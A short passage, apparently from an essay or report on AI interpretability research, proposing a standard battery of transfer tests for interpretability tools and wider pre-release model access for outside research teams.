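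A standard set of transfer tests would replace the guess of 0.3 with a measurement. It could include the 56 probe concepts, a few circuits that researchers already understand, a fixed set of harmful requests and the monitorability tests. Researchers would run it on every new kind of model and record which tools failed and how many hours it took to get each one working again. Developers could shorten that time by giving outside teams the same pre-release access to the model and its analysis software that Google DeepMind's own researchers had.
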